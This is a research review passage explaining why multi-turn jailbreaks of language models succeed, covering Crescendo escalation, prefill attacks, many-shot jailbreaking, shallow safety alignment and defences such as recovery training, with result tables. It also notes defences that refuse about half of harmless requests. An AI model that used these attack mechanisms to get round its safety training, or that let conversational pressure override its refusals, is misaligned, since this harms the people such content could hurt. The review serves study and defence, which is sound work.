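# Why multi-turn jailbreaks work: shallow safety alignment, accumulated context and single-turn training

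## How safety training works and how it fails over a conversation

A multi-turn jailbreak is a conversation that leads a language model, over several turns, to provide something it would refuse if asked directly. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Microsoft researchers published a well-known example, Crescendo, in 2024, and tests from 2026 still show that a model that refuses a harmful request in the first message will often comply some messages later. The explanations depend on how a chat model produces text and what its developers did to make it refuse, so this section covers those first.

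### How a chat model writes a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds of this. If $x$ stands for everything the model reads before replying and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

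$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, including those it has just written. A reply that opens with "I cannot" will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" will most likely continue as an answer. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, but they produce the tokens of that reasoning in the same way.

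A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout a chat. At every turn, the software gives the model the whole transcript, called the context: the developer's standing instructions, all earlier user messages and replies, and the new message. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, represents the reply at turn $t$ as $r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1})$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $q_t$ the new message and $H_{t-1}$ the list of all earlier messages and replies. The model therefore receives the tenth message of a chat as part of a different input than if the same message had opened the chat, and much of the added text is the model's own earlier replies.

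### How training teaches a model to refuse

Pretraining produces a model that continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards, usually in two stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, people (or another model) write good replies to a collection of requests, including refusals of the harmful ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable, token by token. It lowers $-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$ over the examples, where $x$ is the request and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the reply.

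In preference training, the model produces two replies to the same request, a person or a grading model picks the better one, and training makes replies like it more likely. In one common version, a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each reply a score $r$, so that the probability of reply A being preferred to reply B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring replies. The grader should prefer a refusal when the request is harmful but not when it is innocent, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

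Safety training makes a model likely to refuse in contexts like those in its training data, but one has to measure how far that tendency extends to other contexts. Salmani and Lewis (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that most safety procedures train on short, single-prompt examples and give feedback on isolated replies. They cite work from 2022 and 2023 for this, so it may not describe what the largest laboratories do now.

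Commercial services also put barriers around the model. OpenAI describes layers of protection that include refusals learned in training, external classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection and disruption of abuse. A jailbreak of the model alone defeats only the learned refusals.

### The gap between one message and many

The Crescendo attack starts with a harmless question and moves gradually towards its target, using follow-ups that build on the model's own replies. Every message is in ordinary language and looks innocent when read alone. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) illustrates the effect with a harmless target, swearing. Llama-2 70b complied 36.2% of the time when asked for a short history of one swear word with no earlier question, and 99.99% of the time when that request followed a question about the history of English profanity.

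That experiment covered one model from 2023 and one mild taboo. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing given a specific input. That input is one request in a single-turn test and a whole transcript in a multi-turn test, and a good single-turn score need not carry over to multi-turn tests.

Salmani and Lewis ran much longer conversations than most tests do, using three models with public weights: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each model received two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional and one about building weapons. A second copy of the model played a user who kept pursuing the request whatever the answer. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

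For short conversations, they had both sides produce two alternatives at every step and followed all the branches, which gives 2,048 complete paths by the sixth reply. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The number of branches doubles with each message, so for long conversations they sampled single paths instead. They ran 2,500 of these conversations for each model and request, each continuing to the model's 51st reply. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier marked safe.

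| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety starts to decline around the second reply, and most of the loss has happened by the sixth, after which the decline slows but does not stop. Unlike Crescendo attacks, these conversations open with the harmful request itself, so persistence is enough without a careful build-up, at least for these models. The study covers only two requests and three fairly small models, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and Salmani and Lewis present it as a proof of concept.

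*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much broader set of harmful goals. The benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct goals. Song, Liu and colleagues compared these conversations with single-message attacks that another model wrote for the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the attack success rate (the share of attack prompts that draw out harmful output) by up to 44.8 percentage points.

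That figure overstates the conversations' advantage because of how Song and colleagues built the benchmark. They generated candidates and kept those that had already worked, with a threshold of 75% success across several models and judges. Nobody filtered the other collection in the same way.

They also ran a fairer test, on 50 new goals and without training their attack generator any further. Here the gap shrinks a good deal:

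| Target model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Eight per cent of 50 requests is four requests, so the exact sizes of the differences deserve little weight. The direction is the same for all three models, though on Llama the longest conversations did worse than the medium-length ones. The comparison still favours the conversations, because the single messages were the original requests, while the conversations came from a generator that Song and colleagues had trained to attack.

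### What the laboratories report

The models in those two studies are much smaller than the ones most people use. For large commercial models, the main public evidence is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cards discuss single-turn and multi-turn safety separately, and the two do not always improve or worsen together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower single-turn harmless rate than for its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, the newer model improved in conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests than other recent Claude models, but performed about the same as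 Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. In July, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as broadly comparable with Opus 4.8 in both settings.

These comparisons show whether each new model does better or worse over several turns than earlier ones, but they don't measure how much safety any model loses between the first message and the tenth.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners in April 2026. According to *Section 8*, part of an online summary of the model's card, Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. This was the largest gain among ten risk categories. But the summary attributes the gain to updated graders, so some of the 30-point difference may come from the change in grading.

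OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including severe cases where no single request is explicit and the danger comes from the wider context. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards handle context that spans more than one conversation. It also reports there that Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. These rates cover the whole set, so they do not isolate the effect of a long conversation.

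### More turns also mean more attempts

Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request one time in ten, at random. Someone who sends that request in ten separate chats will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If a ten-turn attack on the same model also succeeds 65% of the time, the conversation added nothing beyond the extra tries.

Extra tries make a jailbreak much more likely to succeed. Song and colleagues tested their conversations against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and found that 26.6% succeeded in a single run and 77.9% succeeded at least once in ten runs. Anyone comparing a conversation with a single message therefore has to report how many tries each had.

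Russinovich and Salem's comparison is closer to fair, because one of the rival methods they tested, PAIR, also gets repeated tries, rewriting a single prompt until a version works. On 50 harmful tasks with GPT-4 as the target, an automated version of Crescendo succeeded on 98% of tasks and PAIR on 76%. By average success rate, a stricter measure, the figures were 56.2% and 40.0%. Crescendo did better on both measures, but retrying single prompts also worked often. The article does not give the number of queries each method used, so it is unclear whether they had equal budgets.

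Salmani and Lewis avoid the problem differently, by measuring the share of safe replies at each position in the conversation. A model with a constant 10% failure rate would score 90% at both the first reply and the 51st, so repeated tries alone cannot explain their falling curves. An attacker who gets better at asking could still explain them, since the simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message. But the classifier rated the user's messages as increasingly harmless as the chat went on. After 15 to 20 exchanges, it rated about half or more of them safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This is decent evidence that the latest message alone does not explain the failures. It is weaker than it looks, though, because a message can pass as harmless and still pursue the original aim through indirect wording, as Salmani and Lewis point out.

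The results also depend on which judge labels the replies. Song and colleagues compared an older version of Llama Guard with human raters and found that it wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but only 2.4% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. The exact percentages in the long-conversation study may depend partly on its classifier, but an error that stayed constant through a conversation would not produce a decline.

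Zhang and colleagues tried to hold such conditions fixed. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set, and measured the share of behaviours for which each attack succeeded. They first ran each attack roughly as designed, using its own judge and allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they limited all five to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts, and counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

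| Attack | GPT-4o, original conditions | GPT-4o, equal conditions | GPT-5, original conditions | GPT-5, equal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |

The ranking changes almost completely. Chain of Attack had looked the strongest against both models, but most of its advantage came from search and lenient marking. Stricter judging caused nearly all of the drop in Foot-in-the-Door's success rate. On GPT-4o, requiring all three judges to agree cut it from 86.8% to 17.6%, before any reduction in its budget. Crescendo barely depends on extra tries. With the smaller budget and its usual judge, its success rate on GPT-4o rose slightly, to 79.3%.

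Multi-turn attacks still work under a fair test, but at rates well below the headline ones. The best attack on each model succeeds on about two thirds of the behaviours for GPT-4o and a quarter for GPT-5, which are still serious failure rates. Zhang and colleagues note that the GPT-5 figures may also reflect OpenAI's external safeguards. Because all five attacks use conversations, the comparison doesn't show how much a ten-turn chat adds over ten separate single messages with the same budget and judges.

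Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks to see which mattered. The method of writing messages made the most difference, and the two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both base each new message on the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may let the attacks make better use of the target's replies. If so, part of their strength comes from using the accumulated conversation, which a fixed list of messages does less well.

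Researchers have three main explanations for why multi-turn jailbreaks work, and more than one could be true. The first, shallow safety alignment, is that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, so little restrains the model once a reply has begun without a refusal. The second is that earlier turns change which reply the model is likely to give next, partly through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples earlier in the text. The third is that the training data contain too few multi-turn conversations for a habit of refusing single requests to carry over to later turns.

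## Safety training that changes only the first few tokens of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named the first explanation, shallow safety alignment, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and tested it on single replies. Most of their evidence comes from two small models with public weights, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. Each has a base version, which has only had pretraining, and a chat version with safety training, so researchers can compare the two versions.

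### How much depends on the opening

Safety-trained models tend to refuse in the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with openings like these and let the models continue. The table shows the share of instructions that led to harmful output, as judged by GPT-4.

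| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model's training data contains many refusals, and people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to comply with the request. So a developer could make a base model look nearly as safe as a chat model just by changing how its replies begin.

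That establishes that a shortcut exists, but not that real safety training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful reply $h$ to each instruction $x$ and compared the two models' predictions at every position $k$ in it. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token $v$ the same probability and grows as they disagree:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

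In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful reply, the chat model predicts the next token much as the base model does.

This curve is weak evidence by itself, because earlier work that Qi and colleagues cite found a similar fade in text unrelated to safety. Prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the model's reply and letting it continue, is a more direct test. The Llama chat model almost never complied with these instructions when it wrote its own opening. With five tokens of a harmful reply already in place, it produced harmful output for 42.1% of the instructions. This rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first five. Even with 40 tokens, many replies did not get the judge's top harmfulness score, so safety training acts mainly, but not only, on the opening.

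Fine-tuning gives further evidence. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and six weight updates raised its rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%. Its predictions for the first tokens changed most. They then repeated the attack with a strong penalty on changes to its predictions for the first five tokens and a weak penalty on changes to the rest. With these penalties, the model ended at 4.6% harmful output, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning.

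### Why training stops at the opening

Split a harmful reply $h$ into its first token $h_1$ and everything after it. Its probability is then a product of two factors:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{\text{rest}} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make the product small by shrinking either factor. The numbers below are invented, to show why it matters which one shrinks.

| Model | First token | Rest, given the first token | Whole reply | Whole reply if someone prefills the first token |
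|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shallow safety training | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.0008 | 0.8 |
| Deeper safety training | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |

The last two models look equally safe when tested with the request alone. When someone also supplies the first token of the reply, the shallow model gives the harmful reply 80% of the time and the deeper one 2% of the time.

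Qi and colleagues suggest that the examples for supervised fine-tuning lack recoveries because people don't naturally write replies that begin to help with something harmful and then refuse. In preference training, they argue, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces harmful openings, so the grader has almost no chance to penalise what follows them.

Two later papers look for the cause in the training signal. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that a base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun. In standard fine-tuning, the training signal that raises the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token, so the signal is almost zero when $p$ is 0.99. They prove that if the base model becomes nearly certain of each next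 token after some point, the updates from later positions become very small. Real models are less certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around one half, so the signal from later tokens is weaker but still well above zero.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that in any safety training the training signal weakens later in a reply. Early tokens receive more correction because they influence everything after them, while learning on later tokens remains incomplete. The researchers count "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does, as a sign of incomplete learning. They found more of these in harmful contexts than in ordinary ones, about 45 compared with 30 at the start of a reply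 and 35 compared with 25 further on.

I don't find the marker very convincing.

Most of these tokens are punctuation and formatting. The comparison was between a Llama 3.1 base model and a Llama 3 chat model, so the version change may explain part of the difference. Still, training that penalises the tokens cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

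### Training a model to recover

If the trouble is that the training data contain no replies that start badly and recover, one can add some. Qi and colleagues call these safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply $h$, and then a refusal $r$. In the harmless case of swearing, the reply would begin the history of the word and break off mid-sentence to refuse. They trained the Llama chat model further by minimising

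$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha) \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term makes the refusal more probable after the harmful beginning. The second keeps the model useful by training it on harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's replies $y'$. The training used 256 harmful requests, with $\alpha$ set to 0.2. Half of the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

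| Attack on the Llama chat model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request to make the model likely to begin its reply by complying. Such suffixes still worked in 18–19% of cases. The model became only slightly less useful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a standard test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

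The repair used only a few hundred examples and the ordinary training loss to teach models to refuse as late as 100 tokens into a reply. This suggests that safety training was shallow mainly because it lacked suitable examples, not because later positions are especially hard to train.

But recovery training has limits. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B with 500 prefilled tokens, far more than the original recipe covered. It refused 47–61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary chat model refused at most 1.3% of the time. Recovery training made no useful difference against AutoDAN, an automated method of rewriting prompts, which succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained model and 92% on the ordinary one. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also describe recovery training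 as less effective against unseen attacks.

Other fixes have had similarly uneven results. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains models to abandon an unsafe reply and start again, which more than halved attack success rates in all but one pairing of model and attack. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) lowered the average success rate of prefilling attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama3-8B stayed above 83%.

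### Whether newer models are still shallow

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and found all of them vulnerable to prefill attacks. Larger models were generally no safer, though some reasoning models partly resisted. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that 25 prefilled tokens brought refusal rates below 10% on several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, resisted longer prefills but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

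Evidence on the newest commercial models is harder to get. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefilled replies, according to Agno's software release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). This restriction blocks the prefill attack whether or not a model's safety alignment is shallow, and it stops outside researchers from using prefilled replies to find out.

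Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports a KL divergence from the base model that stays high throughout replies to harmful requests. This means that the two models' predictions differ, but it doesn't show that the trained model would recover from a reply that starts harmfully. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), finds evidence in selected models and settings for the broader idea that later training changes refusals more readily than knowledge and reasoning. The evidence for shallow safety training is also limited to selected models and settings.

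### From one reply to a conversation

Qi and colleagues did not test a multi-turn attack, and they use "depth" to mean depth within one reply. Extending their result to conversations is therefore an inference, and it only partly explains why multi-turn jailbreaks work.

Shallow safety alignment can explain why a reply that has begun to comply continues to do so, but not why it began that way. Each new turn starts a new reply, where the tendency to refuse is strongest, and a Crescendo attack doesn't supply the reply's first token. In the swearing experiment, an earlier question made Llama-2 70b far more likely to comply, even though the model still generated its own opening and only the context had changed. The long conversations that Salmani and Lewis ran pose the same problem for this explanation, since the models mostly refused at first and complied some replies later. Measurements of Crescendo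 conversations also show the openings themselves shifting from refusal to compliance.

Chat software marks the start of each model reply with a few special tokens, called the assistant header. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted this header again in the middle of harmful replies, and the models often began to refuse. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the refusal rate back to over 95%, even after 500 prefilled tokens. So harmful text in the context does not by itself prevent a refusal if a new header follows it. Every turn of a conversation adds a new header, yet multi-turn attacks still succeed. This gives some reason to doubt that a conversation works like a very long prefill, with the model's earlier replies as the harmful beginning.

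The difference may lie in what the model can detect when it starts replying. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless conversations using the model's internal activity at the header. These were more than 99.5% accurate across many open models and at various points in the reply. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the two kinds of conversation overlapped right after the user's prompt and separated only as the reply grew longer. This observation is suggestive at best, because it comes from a two-dimensional projection of one layer. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a related result for successful Crescendo attacks on Llama-3-8B and on a version with circuit breakers, a 2024 defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful output. Both versions tended to represent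 the Crescendo inputs as more benign than harmful.

These findings suggest that the earlier turns make the request look harmless when the model would normally refuse. By the time the reply became recognisably harmful, the model would be past the first few tokens, where its safety training has most effect. No experiment here tests this explanation directly.

### Moving the decision to the front

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly links shallow safety training to multi-turn attacks. It argues that the attacker steers the chat until a compliant opening is the natural way to continue. Its defence adds a deliberate decision to the opening rather than trying to make safety training deeper. At every turn, the model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label, either comply or refuse, and then its reply.

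They trained this with reinforcement learning on scripted conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless. In the simpler version, the model gets a reward of 1 if its label on the last turn matches the known type of conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. In the second version, another model judges the reply, and there is a third label for steering the user towards something safe. The table shows the average share of attack conversations that ended safely across five test sets, and the share of harmless requests the model refused on XSB, a test of overcaution.

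| Version | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless refused | Qwen3-8B: safe | Qwen3-8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 30.0% | 46.1% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuned on safe replies | 75.9% | 45.6% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| Decision format, no training | 66.3% | 33.8% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Decision format, label reward | 90.4% | 54.4% | 93.4% | 56.8% |
| Decision format, judge reward | 92.9% | 50.0% | 87.6% | 42.6% |

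The gains in safety are large, but the models refuse around half of the harmless requests on this test, so Ma and colleagues understate the loss of helpfulness when they call it modest. Attacks written by people also remained hard to stop, and the label-reward version of Llama ended safely on only 58.5% of them.

All the trained versions learned from multi-turn attacks, so some of the improvement may come from those conversations rather than from the early decision. Plain fine-tuning on the same data raised Llama's safe rate by 16 points. But the early decision also matters. When Ma and colleagues removed the label and kept the assessment, the reward and the data, safety fell on every test set, and on the human-written attacks it fell below the original model's.

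Ma and colleagues also overwrote the label on the final turn of 104 attacks. Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models safe every time, much as a refusal opening had for Qi and colleagues' base models. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models far less safe, but the trained models remained much safer than them, so training had changed more than the choice of label. This extra protection was still limited in depth. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal and then prefilled part of a harmful reply, the trained Llama held up for a while before weakening, but the trained Qwen soon did little better than the untrained one.

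These experiments are good evidence that a short stretch at the start of a reply can control the rest, even late in a conversation. They don't show how earlier turns make a compliant start more likely. The attacks also followed fixed scripts regardless of the model's replies, so an attacker who adapts to those replies, as in Crescendo, could well do better than these figures suggest.

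## How earlier turns change the next reply

Russinovich and Salem's profanity experiment isolates the effect of context because they could change the earlier turns while keeping the request the same. They used three requests to Llama-2 70b: (A) a short history of English profanity, (B) a short history of one swear word, and (C) a paragraph using "it". A variant of C replaces "it" with the word itself.

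| Final request | Success when A opened the chat | Success without A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 99.99% | 36.2% |
| C, following B | 99.9% | 17.3% |
| C with the word named, following B | under 1% | not reported |

After A and B, the version of C that says "it" almost always succeeds, while the version that names the word almost always fails, even though both ask for the same thing. So having complied earlier doesn't make this model agree to every later request. Naming the word isn't enough to cause a refusal either, since B also names it and nearly always succeeds after A. The model seems to refuse when the latest message, read alone, asks it to swear. Earlier turns let the user avoid sending such a message, because they establish what "it" refers to.

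Pronouns can't fully explain the effect, though. Without A, request C still contains "it", but C mostly fails. This is partly because B fails about two thirds of the time without A. But if C can succeed only after B has, then C succeeded in about half of the chats where B did (17.3 divided by 36.2), compared with nearly all of them when A came first, so the opening question apparently still helps two turns later.

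Russinovich and Salem also measured the effect in a case where the model had nothing to refuse. They gave the same model a friendly sentence addressed to a man called Frank and added increasingly angry context. As they did, the probability that a sentence starting with "You" would continue with a swear word rose significantly. Any model trained to continue text should behave this way, since an insult is more likely to follow a quarrel than a friendly remark.

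In a third measurement, Russinovich and Salem took a reply from a successful attack, added its sentences to the context one by one, and compared how likely the model was to begin its next reply with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I cannot". Some sentences pushed the model towards compliance more than others. The success rate stayed high even without the most influential sentence, so the effect did not depend on that sentence alone.

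### Learning from examples in the context

Russinovich and Salem compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In-context learning is a possible explanation that doesn't rely on human psychology. A model that reads several English words, each with its French translation, will usually translate the next English word into French, although its weights haven't changed. Examples of an assistant answering harmful questions could likewise lead the model to answer the next one.

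Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested this idea in 2024 with made-up dialogues. Each prompt contained up to hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers, followed by the question that the researchers wanted the model to answer. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The improvement followed a power law in the number of examples, $n$:

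$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is small when the harmful reply is likely. $C$ sets how resistant the model is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how fast that resistance falls as examples are added, and $K$ is the value the curve approaches as examples increase without limit. Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form on ordinary tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which is some evidence that the attack works through the same mechanism as in-context learning in general. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger $\alpha$, so they learned the harmful pattern faster.

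The formula also shows what a defence has to change. If $K$ is zero, bringing the left side down to some level $L$ takes

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

examples. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, a number chosen only for illustration. A defence that doubles $C$ then forces the attacker to supply four times as many examples, which helps only until someone supplies them. Anil and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did this: they raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ about where it was. Even training on many-shot attacks themselves, with up to ten examples each, had the same result.

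Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more encouraging result on Llama-3.1-8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Some of these attacks used the model's real markers for user and assistant, and others used imitations, which an attacker would need if the software removed the real markers from user input. When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, two judge models rated only 3–4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 97–100% after fine-tuning. The curve flattened substantially, often completely. The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless number task from examples.

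Ackerman and Panickssery think the imitation markers in the training data explain why their result differs from the earlier one. However, their model could read only 8,192 tokens, so they couldn't test hundreds of examples. On one of their three sets of harmful questions, the fine-tuned model still became more vulnerable as the number of examples grew, and they estimate that about 256 examples would have jailbroken it.

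Adding text to the prompt is a defence that takes fewer resources. Anil and colleagues found that warnings before and after a 205-example attack cut its success rate from 61% to 2%, whereas examples of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds one fixed example of a refusal after the user's final request. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced many-shot success from 63.5% to 4.2%. The same example left the rate at 58.0% when placed at the start of the context and at 42.5% when placed in the middle.

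Chen and colleagues explain the attack as temporary fine-tuning, in which each harmful example shifts the model's internal representation of the final request and the refusal added after the request shifts it back. When they increased the number of harmful examples from one to 16, the representation of a fixed harmful request did move steadily from the region of harmful prompts to that of benign ones. But the added refusal cannot move it back, because models of this kind compute each token's representation only from that token and the text before it. The refusal can only change what the model computes afterwards. The defence may work simply because a refusal is the last text before the model's reply.

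### Whether Crescendo is a short many-shot attack

Many-shot prompts use dozens or hundreds of fabricated exchanges, while automated Crescendo attacks typically stop at about ten turns. If Crescendo worked the same way, a model that resists a long list of harmful examples should also resist a short conversation. Chen and colleagues ran both attacks on HarmBench, so their results allow a rough check of this prediction. The success rate is the share of attacks that the classifier Llama Guard 3 judged harmful.

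| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | Many-shot, refusal added | Crescendo, refusal added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 77.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 48.8% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |

The two small models are vulnerable to both attacks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly resist the many-shot prompts, but Crescendo still succeeds against them about half the time. Chen and colleagues say the comparison used 32 examples, although their scaling results list some of the same rates under 64 or 256. Even 32 is well above the number of turns in a Crescendo conversation.

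The power law is a poor model of Crescendo. It describes $n$ separate examples of the same bad behaviour, and most turns of a Crescendo conversation contain no bad behaviour to copy. If the model picks up a pattern there, it must be a looser one, such as continuing to answer questions on a subject already under discussion. Crescendo also adapts to each reply, which a fixed list of examples can't do, so the gap in the table may come partly from better-aimed questions as well as from context. Many-shot jailbreaking does show that text in the context can overcome safety training without any change to the weights.

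### Whether it matters that the words are the model's own

Crescendo builds on the model's own replies, and one possible explanation for its success is that the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025) provides the best test of this idea by examining how a model represents the same harmful reply after different conversation histories.

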